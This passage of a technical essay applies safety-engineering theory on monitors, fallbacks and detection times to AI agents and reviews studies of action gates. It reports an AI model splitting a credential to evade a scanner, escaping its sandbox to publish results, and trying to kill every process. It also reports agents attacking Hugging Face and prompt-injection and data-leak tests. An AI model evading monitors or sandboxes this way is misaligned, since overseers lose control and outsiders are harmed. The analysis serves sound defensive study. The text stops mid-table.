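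*Certified Control* (2021) describes two sets of states that determine when the switch happens. The *safe region* contains the states in which the machine is within its operating limits and nothing bad has happened. The smaller *recovery region* contains only the states from which the safety controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but it left the recovery region well before that point.

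The complex controller therefore has standing permission to issue any command while the car is within the recovery region. The monitor checks the state of the car, unlike the shop's gate, which checks each refund. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for renewing the permission. At each check, the monitor calculates which states the machine could reach if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If any of those states is inadmissible, the safety controller takes over immediately.

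This argument does not rely on the complex controller's record, so the guarantee, unlike a permission based on clean refunds, still holds when the owner replaces that controller. *S3A* extends the same reasoning to a controller infected with malware.

The guarantee depends instead on the monitor and the safety controller, which have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share an operating system and it crashes, the car has no fallback. One remedy, which *S3A* describes, is to put the monitor and the safety controller on a separate chip.

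Someone also has to establish that the fallback works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two approaches. One verifies the safety controller and the switching logic thoroughly in advance. The other assumes nothing about the backup controller. It has that controller calculate a course while the machine runs and checks that the course is safe, so the machine can always revert to the last course that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though they sometimes issue unsafe commands.

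### How far from the wall to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall, and its safety controller can brake at 5 m/s². If v is the speed and b the deceleration, the stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 400 / 10 = 40 metres

The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 2 metres between checks. If the monitor reads 41 metres and leaves the complex controller in charge, the car will be 39 metres from the wall at the next check, too close to stop by braking. The monitor therefore has to switch at any reading below 42 metres.

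That figure assumes a constant speed. But the complex controller isn't trusted, so the monitor should allow for the worst it could do in a tenth of a second, which is to accelerate. Brakes also take time to work, and wet roads lengthen the stopping distance. Each row of the table includes the difficulties from the rows above it.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
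| Braking starts at once | 40 m |
| The next check is 0.1 s away | 42 m |
| The controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until then | 43.2 m |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to bite | 53.4 m |
| The road is wet and halves the deceleration | 94.6 m |

A faster monitor would help very little here. Even with continuous checks, the car in the last row would need 90 metres, because it covers nearly all of that distance during the response. The wet road also shows that a perfect monitor can fail to prevent a crash if the engineers are wrong about the fallback. If they tested the brakes only on dry roads and set the switch at 53.4 metres, the car would hit the wall on a wet road even though the switch worked as designed.

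The wall is also an easier case because it doesn't move. If a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the car is immediately outside the recovery region, and no rule for switching to the fallback helps. The engineers can only narrow the permission from the start, for instance by having the monitor enforce a lower speed where children might appear.

### Harm that somebody can still undo

The example suggests a general condition for relying on an alarm. Start the clock when the system sets out on a harmful course. Let T_d be the time until the monitor detects this, T_r the further time until the response has taken effect, and T_h the time until the harm becomes irreversible. The monitor and the fallback prevent the harm only if

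T_d + T_r < T_h

(For the car it is easier to count in metres, because braking also postpones the collision.)

With bank refunds, T_h is almost zero once the payment service has accepted the instruction, so the manager's one-minute alerts can't prevent a bad payment. But she could lengthen T_h by having the shop collect the day's refunds and send them all at 6 p.m. The alert takes a minute and she needs up to half an hour to look into a refund and cancel it, so any refund that the agent issues after 5:29 p.m. should wait for the next day's batch. With that rule, she could let the agent issue refunds all day without approving any of them, provided that the monitor recognises the bad ones.

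Store credit has a similar advantage, since the shop can cancel it until the customer spends it. But once someone has read an email that reveals a secret, the disclosure can't be undone.

When irreversible harm arrives in small amounts, the same sum, T_d + T_r, limits how much of it occurs. If the agent can pay one $200 refund a minute and the manager needs 31 minutes to stop it, she could lose $6,200. The payment service pays out at most $5,000 a day, so its limit protects her better than the alarm does.

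Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The condition above is much narrower, but an organisation can measure T_r by timing a drill. T_d is harder to measure, because a monitor that fails to recognise a kind of harm has no detection time for it.

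The response must also leave the system in a safe state. Stopping the refund agent makes customers wait, but stopping an aircraft's flight controls makes it crash. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies, so its fallback has to finish the move or reverse it.

### Certification that continues while the system runs

In safety engineering, certification is a judgement that deploying a given system in a given context won't pose unacceptable risks. Certifiers traditionally make that judgement once, before the system enters service. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, argues that some of the work can happen later. The paper concerns systems that adapt to unanticipated events, such as major structural damage to an aircraft. Testing beforehand can't cover all such events.

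His framework is the *assurance case*, which states its claims, evidence and argument explicitly. (An assurance case about safety is a *safety case*.) Rushby suggests writing the core of the argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The system S satisfies the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Once the engineers have written down the assumptions, they can ask which ones a monitor could check while the system runs. For the batch of refunds, R might be that no flagged account receives money. The assumptions would include that the alert works and that a manager is awake, both of which a monitor could easily check.

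Rushby says that a monitor cannot check some assumptions directly. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth began moving wildly because its autopilot was receiving essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. Monitoring that assumption directly would have required a reliable way to detect faulty accelerometers, which the designers lacked. For such cases, he proposes two other kinds of monitoring. One compares the software's behaviour with its behaviour in tests, though a difference may mean either a fault or an untested situation. The other checks safety properties of the whole system.

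He argues that these properties should come from the assurance case, not from the detailed requirements for each component. Critical software almost always meets its detailed requirements, and the serious faults are usually in the requirements themselves. In the shop, a monitor that checked whether the agent filled in every field of the refund form would rarely raise an alarm and would miss the refunds that mattered.

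An alarm is useful only if it leads to a suitable response, and there may be few responses to choose from. Rushby's example is a jet engine, for which there were only four: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. Diagnosing a fault more precisely than is needed to choose among them is wasted effort. The manager also has few options, so her monitor doesn't need to identify why a refund looks wrong if she would cancel it anyway.

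Rushby calls his title provocative and doesn't claim that monitoring can replace assurance before deployment. As the theorem shows, somebody has to construct the argument from the assumptions to R, and decide that R is good enough, before the system starts. A monitor can then check whether an assumption still holds, which gives the owner grounds for continuing the permission or withdrawing it.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

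*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much a fallback can improve on an unreliable system when there are two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The analysis is modelled on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the plant's safety assessment required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a *demand* is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If either system requests a shutdown, the reactor shuts down.

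Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together more often than once in a million, the figure given by multiplying their failure probabilities, because some demands are harder than others. If the first channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the second channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments confirmed that separately written programs do not fail independently.

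Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether the simple channel is *perfect*, meaning that it never fails to prevent the critical failure, however long it runs. A simple enough channel is "possibly perfect", and an assessor can assign a probability to its being imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then has three steps.

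1. The system fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B. Once we know p_A, this fact tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is one chance in 100 that B has any flaw at all, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands. Both inputs can be established in practice. By the zero-failure bound, about 30,000 demands without a failure support the figure for A, whereas testing the whole system to one in a million would take 3 million. The figure for B comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that its program is correct.

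The bound holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors only have beliefs about them. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the developers understood the task, and accepts the figures above in that case. If they misunderstood it, she expects A to fail once in 100 demands and is certain that B is flawed. Multiplying her average figure for A by her average figure for B gives about 4 failures in a million demands, but averaging the product over the two cases gives about 100 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 percent chance that the developers misunderstood the task, which would affect both channels.

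Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. The example then gives 11 failures in a million, ten of them due to C, so improving either channel would hardly change the total. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to the problem with a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Povyakalo take another approach, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

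The third step can fail for AI agents. A reactor doesn't look for flaws in its protection system, but an agent might, and might misbehave only after finding one. Suppose the monitor has a flaw with probability 10⁻², and the agent finds any flaw, exploits it every time, and otherwise behaves perfectly. The agent's overall probability of misbehaving is then 10⁻², and multiplying by p_B gives 10⁻⁴. The real probability that harm gets through is 10⁻², a hundred times higher, because the agent misbehaves exactly when the monitor fails.

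Developers of monitors built from language models usually know of cases their monitors have missed. A monitor that has missed even one case is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A, as though there were no monitor. The monitor may still catch nearly everything, but the argument from perfection no longer supports relying on it, and somebody has to measure how often it fails when the agent misbehaves. Using a second copy of the agent's own model as the monitor raises that failure rate if both have the same blind spots. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) identifies such correlated faults as common in learned components and recommends channels that use different algorithms or sensors.

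### Missed alarms and false alarms

At Sizewell, the two channels do the same job. More often, one channel does the whole job and the other can only raise an alarm, after which the rest of the system ignores the first channel or something else takes over. Littlewood and Rushby call this a *monitored architecture*. An AI agent with a monitor is closer to this design than to Sizewell's. The monitor can fail by missing a violation (a Type 1 failure) or by raising a false alarm (a Type 2 failure).

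Write F_A for the rate at which the working channel violates a safety requirement, P₁ for the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a violation, and M₁ for the rate of failures due to shared parts, such as a sensor that both channels use. The rate of missed violations is then at most

M₁ + F_A × P₁

If M₁ is small, a monitor with one chance in 1,000 of such a flaw reduces undetected violations about a thousandfold.

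The rate of false alarms is harder to keep low, because the working channel's reliability doesn't reduce it. It is at most M₂ + F₂ × P₂, where P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes false alarms, F₂ is the rate of false alarms if it does, and M₂ again covers shared parts. Multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes, then adding the results, gives the total risk. When false alarms cause large losses, the designers may need P₂ to be as low as one in a million, unless they have tested the monitor enough to show that F₂ is low.

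On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while, when they needed them most. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. Implausible data was a poor sign of an electronic fault, and making the monitor more likely to be perfect would not have helped.

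Efforts to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two computers that controlled the pumps had lost the ability to send its commands. An independent monitor gave a low-fuel warning, but the warning system blocked such warnings unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They themselves would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, because an abnormal distribution appears much earlier in the flight and seldom occurs without a fault. A false alarm would have done little harm in any case, since the pilots would only have worked through a checklist.

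The manager's false alarms also do little harm. If her monitor flags a good refund, the customer waits until the next day's batch, so the manager can set the monitor to react to weak evidence. She could not do that if every alarm shut down the whole shop.

### Pausing an agent and asking its user

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for days. Only OpenAI's staff could use the model, and in the summer of 2026 the company paused even that use after the model repeatedly got round restrictions. It restored limited access after making several changes, including adding a monitor that reads the whole sequence of the model's actions.

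One incident shows why the monitor needs to see the whole sequence of actions. The model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, but a scanner blocked the request because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran. A monitor that checked each tool call separately might have allowed every step. The model also adapted its behaviour to a flaw in its monitor, as in the case where the product bound fails.

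When the new monitor suspects that the model is bypassing a limit, the fallback is to pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue. Pausing is safe for most programming work, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the user's time. Pausing works less well for actions that take effect outside the session. In another incident, OpenAI had told the model to report its results on a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it, and then posted the results to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it and went on to use the method, so T_h for publication is the time it takes a stranger to read the page.

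OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The post gives no numbers, and since OpenAI had used observed failures to build its new evaluations, the replay is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure. At least one of the misses was of low severity only by luck. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command happened to time out.

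OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This evidence covers a short period and only violations that someone would have noticed. OpenAI also says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has been tuning them to interrupt less. Each such change lowers one of Littlewood and Rushby's two error rates but may raise the other, so OpenAI would need to test again for missed violations after every adjustment.

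### An attack that its operator traced a week later

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

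OpenAI had a good fallback because it could switch its agents off. But T_d alone was longer than the whole attack, so the fallback came too late to prevent any of it. The victim had disclosed the attack four days before the operator traced it. Any records OpenAI held about its agents could help explain the incident, but in July they had not led anyone to stop it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident, along with early evidence about the hacking abilities of an upcoming model called Astra, as a reason for stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also describes OpenAI's expanded monitoring, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at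 every *token*, the small unit of text in which a model writes, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring requires extra computing, estimated at 20 percent of the computing being monitored.

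Doubt now leads to a pause, which is the right default where a false alarm causes only delay. An hour would also be a great improvement on the nine days between the start of the July attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. But OpenAI counts the hour from when a concern arises, while T_d starts when the agent sets out on a harmful course, so the hour doesn't start if the classifiers miss the behaviour. The long-horizon model took an hour to find its way out of the sandbox, so an alarm at its first attempt might have led to a pause just before or just after it escaped.

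OpenAI can also increase T_h, the other side of the inequality. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access. Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers separate the models from the outside world, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through. Each barrier that takes time to breach increases T_h. OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It shouldn't rely on monitoring alone either, because a pause within the hour comes too late if an agent can do its damage in a minute.

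### A safety case for a training run

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, during training. OpenAI wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

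Approving a training run is a very broad standing permission. The model will take an enormous number of actions that nobody has seen in advance, and those who approve the run rely on the monitor to catch the bad ones. In Rushby's notation, R might be that the run causes no serious harm outside the laboratory. The argument might then rest on four assumptions:

- A₁: the sandbox would hold for at least several hours against a model that was trying to escape.
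- A₂: the monitor would recognise such an attempt within minutes.
- A₃: the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is trying to do.
- A₄: the run would stop within an hour of an alarm.

With these figures, detection and response finish before the escape does.

OpenAI's guidelines are most concrete about A₄. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a run is to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The run therefore stops if the staff are asleep or too busy to respond. The automatic pause doesn't help if somebody acknowledges an alert without investigating it, which tired people tend to do when most alarms are false.

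The guidelines also require human checks on the argument itself. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect. This is close to what Rushby proposed in 2008, since the permission lasts only as long as its assumptions hold. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, so there is no record yet of how often anyone uses a veto.

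A₃ is the assumption that OpenAI has the least power to enforce. OpenAI uses *monitorability* to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing it down. The model that split the credential stated, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. If a later model did the same without saying why, the monitor would have only the fragments and the program that joined them to go on.

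A loss of monitorability would also be hard to notice from the alarms, because a model produces fewer of them whether its reasoning reveals less or its behaviour improves. OpenAI therefore has to test monitorability separately, and says it does so during training and before deployment. Rushby would want A₃ to be tested like this, as an assumption that may fail and needs continued checking.

By December OpenAI wanted other developers to run a similar test. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by the company, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before they pushed their models past agreed limits, and the first check would concern monitorability. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check, and the check's value depends on both. A developer could score well at catching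 planted examples of cheating that a model describes in plain words, but this would reveal little about whether it could catch cheating that a model no longer describes.

A developer whose model fails the check needs a fallback that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. It could restrict the model to tasks in which every action is reversible, or give it no tools at all. It could also delay the model's public release, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release protects the public, but the developer's own staff and systems are still exposed if it keeps using the model internally.

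## How well monitors perform as gates on AI agents' actions

Monitoring a whole training run gives researchers few chances to count the monitor's mistakes, because serious incidents are rare and some go unnoticed. A gate on single actions approves or blocks every action proposed to it. Researchers who know which actions were acceptable can count the gate's *misses* (bad actions it allows) and *wrongful refusals* (good actions it blocks). Published miss rates range from zero to 81 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tests.

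### How a tool call waits for its verdict

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. To refund the cracked mixer, it would name the refund tool and give the amount, the account and the order number. The language model only writes the call. A separate program, the agent framework, reads the call and contacts the payment service.

Many frameworks have a *hook*, a point at which the framework stops and consults another program. In the design that *Before the Tool Call* describes, a call goes through four steps:

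1. The model writes the call.
2. The framework passes the call to the gate and waits.
3. The gate compares it with the policy, and signs and returns its decision.
4. If the decision is "allow", the framework executes the call. If it is "deny", the framework gives the model the reason for the refusal.

After a refusal, the agent can try something else, so a wrongful refusal usually means one more attempt. In Claude Code, the model has instructions to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

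Only some connections to an agent let a gate hold a call before it runs. Wang, of Ond Holdings, rates control as strong for a hook or for code built into the agent's software, moderate for a gateway at the boundary of an outside service, and weak for an observer that receives the results afterwards. A miss rate measured with a hook is a poor guide to how well a monitor would control a hosted agent that only sends reports.

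Gates also differ in what they read, which limits what they can decide.

| Kind of gate | What it reads | A question it can decide | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The tool's name, the inputs and the limits in force | Is the refund within $200? | Did the user want this? |
| Check on data sources | Also where each value came from, where it is going and why | May this customer's income go to this advertiser? | Is the offer a good one? |
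| Language-model classifier | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Did the user probably ask for this? | What will this unread script do? |
| Check on effects | What the command did in a trial run | Does this script delete source code? | What will the payment service do? |

### Fixed rules against persuasive attackers

*Before the Tool Call* tests a gate developed by a company that its author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded. The company runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Uchibeke reports that they succeeded in 74.6 percent of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one.

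Both cases used the same gate. Under the permissive policy, which allowed any merchant and had high limits, attackers made 788 attempts. The model declined to write a transfer request in 202 of them. It wrote requests in the other 586, and the gate refused five. The 74.6 percent is therefore the rate at which attackers got past the model when the gate refused almost nothing.

The restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. The agent couldn't have paid anyone, so an attacker could succeed only by finding a fault in the software. All 879 attempts failed, so by the zero-failure bound, such attackers are unlikely to find a fault more than about once in 300 tries. But a bank couldn't operate with this policy. Everyone in the contest was an attacker, so the results also don't show how many honest transfers a stricter policy would block. The attackers chose their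 own levels, and the comparison covers only the first and last of the five.

The contest does illustrate why fixed rules are useful. In several sessions, attackers convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. The gate still blocked it because the amount was over the limit or the recipient wasn't on the list, and nothing the attacker told the model could change that. The gate would miss a large transfer split into small ones, because this version checks each call separately. Uchibeke is drafting a version that keeps running totals.

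Such checks are fast. Uchibeke's online service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds because each decision started a new Python process. Fatmi reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds for his prototype of Faramesh, with 95 percent of decisions finished within 9.61 milliseconds. Tool calls often take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds, so none of these delays would matter much to a refund agent.

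Fatmi tested his prototype on a single Apple M1 computer, with test software he had written himself. The tests show that a gate can decide quickly and handle simultaneous requests. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, the prototype never executed it twice. But the workload doesn't separate good actions from bad ones, so the tests don't measure a miss rate. They also can't show how the gate would perform over a network, with a policy that somebody else had written, or against an attack its developer hadn't thought of.

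He also reports a *coverage* of 0.9993, which falls to 0.9987 when the test includes deliberate attempts to bypass the gate. He defines coverage as

1 − (executions without a valid permit) / (all attempts to execute)

Read literally, the coverage figures mean that 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without a permit in normal operation, and 13 in 10,000 with the bypass attempts. But his table of attacks shows no successful bypass in tens of thousands of tries, and he attributes the gap to malformed requests and probes that the test itself injected. If the gate blocked those probes, they shouldn't count as executions, and the coverage figure would mainly reflect how many probes he sent. Either way, it describes a test program in which every tool requires a permit. The shop's own coverage depends on whether its payment service also requires one.

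### Checking where each value came from

Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to read a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and to send offers through an outside marketing service. A rule that allows both lets the agent send the customer's income bracket to the marketing service. To prevent this, the gate has to track where each value in the call came from and check whether it may go to that destination for that purpose.

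Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, measured how often models write such calls. They asked five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. A memo that an attacker could have influenced claimed that the protected details were required, for example for an audit. The researchers tested each configuration with every combination of six levels of pressure in the memo and four strengths of privacy instruction, for a total of 120 calls. Half of the calls disclosed protected data, and those calls included an average of 3.25 of the four protected details.

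Stricter instructions reduced disclosures from 20 of 30 calls under the weakest instructions to 8 of 30 under the strongest. All eight came from the Claude models. The two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in their combined 12 calls under the strongest instructions, but with so few calls, that result is consistent with a disclosure rate of up to 22 percent.

These figures measure how often the agent proposed a bad call, not how often a monitor missed one, because the researchers collected the calls on their own machine without sending them. They show how often a gate would have to block a call if the shop relied on instructions to protect its customers' data. Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the source, purpose, destination and field of each value before the call runs. For such a monitor, the rule "income may not go to the marketing service" is as precise as a $200 limit,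 provided the software labelled the income when the agent first read it.

The model may still disclose the information in other words, such as by describing a rich customer as "suited to our premium range". A monitor that searches for the exact income bracket would miss this. A monitor could instead treat everything the model writes after reading the income as derived from it, but would then block nearly every offer.

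### A classifier in the user's place

Rules and labels work only if someone has written down what the agent may do. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) hasn't specified which ones. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to judge whether the user's request covers an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions start in this mode on every plan from release 2.1.283. A code repository can't switch the mode on through its own settings file, which makes sense because the files an agent works on shouldn't be able to widen its permissions.

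According to Anthropic, tool calls that only read or search run without being judged by the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review and undo them later. The classifier judges all other calls, including shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page never reaches it. But the classifier also has less information to judge by. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or invented it.

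The monitor's fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on each call and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Good actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
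| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful refusals but more than doubles the misses. The 17 percent miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The full classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but let the action through because it treated a sign of possible consent in the user's words as actual consent. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hadn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

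### Why one gate has several miss rates

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81.0 percent of unsafe actions. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. Each request specified exactly which items the agent could touch, but there were similar items nearby. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the list also contained a colleague's job for ticket 4819.

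The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8 percent). Another language model judged which actions were safe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier. The command for cancelling jobs was sometimes unavailable, and the agent then edited the file that listed the jobs. The classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. This is a gap wherever such files control live systems. But the researchers had simulated the job system with files in the project folder, and on many real systems the list of running jobs is kept elsewhere. The 81.0 percent figure therefore depends partly on how they built the simulation.

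Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. These rates are still far worse than Anthropic's, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample can't include overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they stress that their results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

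Auto mode has been through several other tests, which Anthropic ran or commissioned. The classifier also changed between some of them.

| Unsafe actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Not stated | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% |
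| Real overreach by Claude | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous maintenance requests, actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous maintenance requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The classifier does well when an action looks dangerous regardless of who asked for it, but badly when the danger depends on which of two similar targets the user meant. Ji and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in their test, where auto mode missed 94.4 percent of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 77.6 percent when it covered a wide range, although part of that difference came from the mix of tasks.

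A perfect score can also be weak evidence that a gate works. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the same models with no gate, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

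Rates of wrongful refusal depend on the mix of actions too. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a collection of 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Under auto mode's routing rules, only 2,110 would reach a reviewer, and 2,051 of those are shell commands. A classifier that blocked 20 actions would wrongly refuse 0.5 percent of all 4,000, but 0.9 percent of the 2,110 it judged. The dataset's documentation warns against quoting any single rate as a monitor's false-positive rate, partly because the actions come from only 61 users.

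A classifier can also fail because it learned from the wrong material. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that combines rules with several models. With every check switched on, it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of those cases, a classifier trained to recognise hostile text mistook ordinary requests to write a file or send an email for attacks, with a stated confidence of 1.00. The rules blocked none of the 50. In the default setting, which sends the troublesome kinds of action to a different model, the gate blocked none either, though with only 50 actions tested, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could still be nearly 6 percent.

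### Running the command before approving it

Some dangers don't appear in the command itself. For example, "make clean" is meant to delete temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it actually deletes. In one project it might remove old build files, and in another the source code. Like the shop's monitor with the two refunds to account 4471, a gate that reads only the command must treat both projects alike.

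*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a gate that runs an agent's command before approving or rejecting it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network, runs the command and records which files changed and which secrets the command read. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the saved copy if it doesn't. The verdict still comes before the command's commit point, because Caper can undo everything the command did.

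Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (rules, with a model for doubtful cases) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
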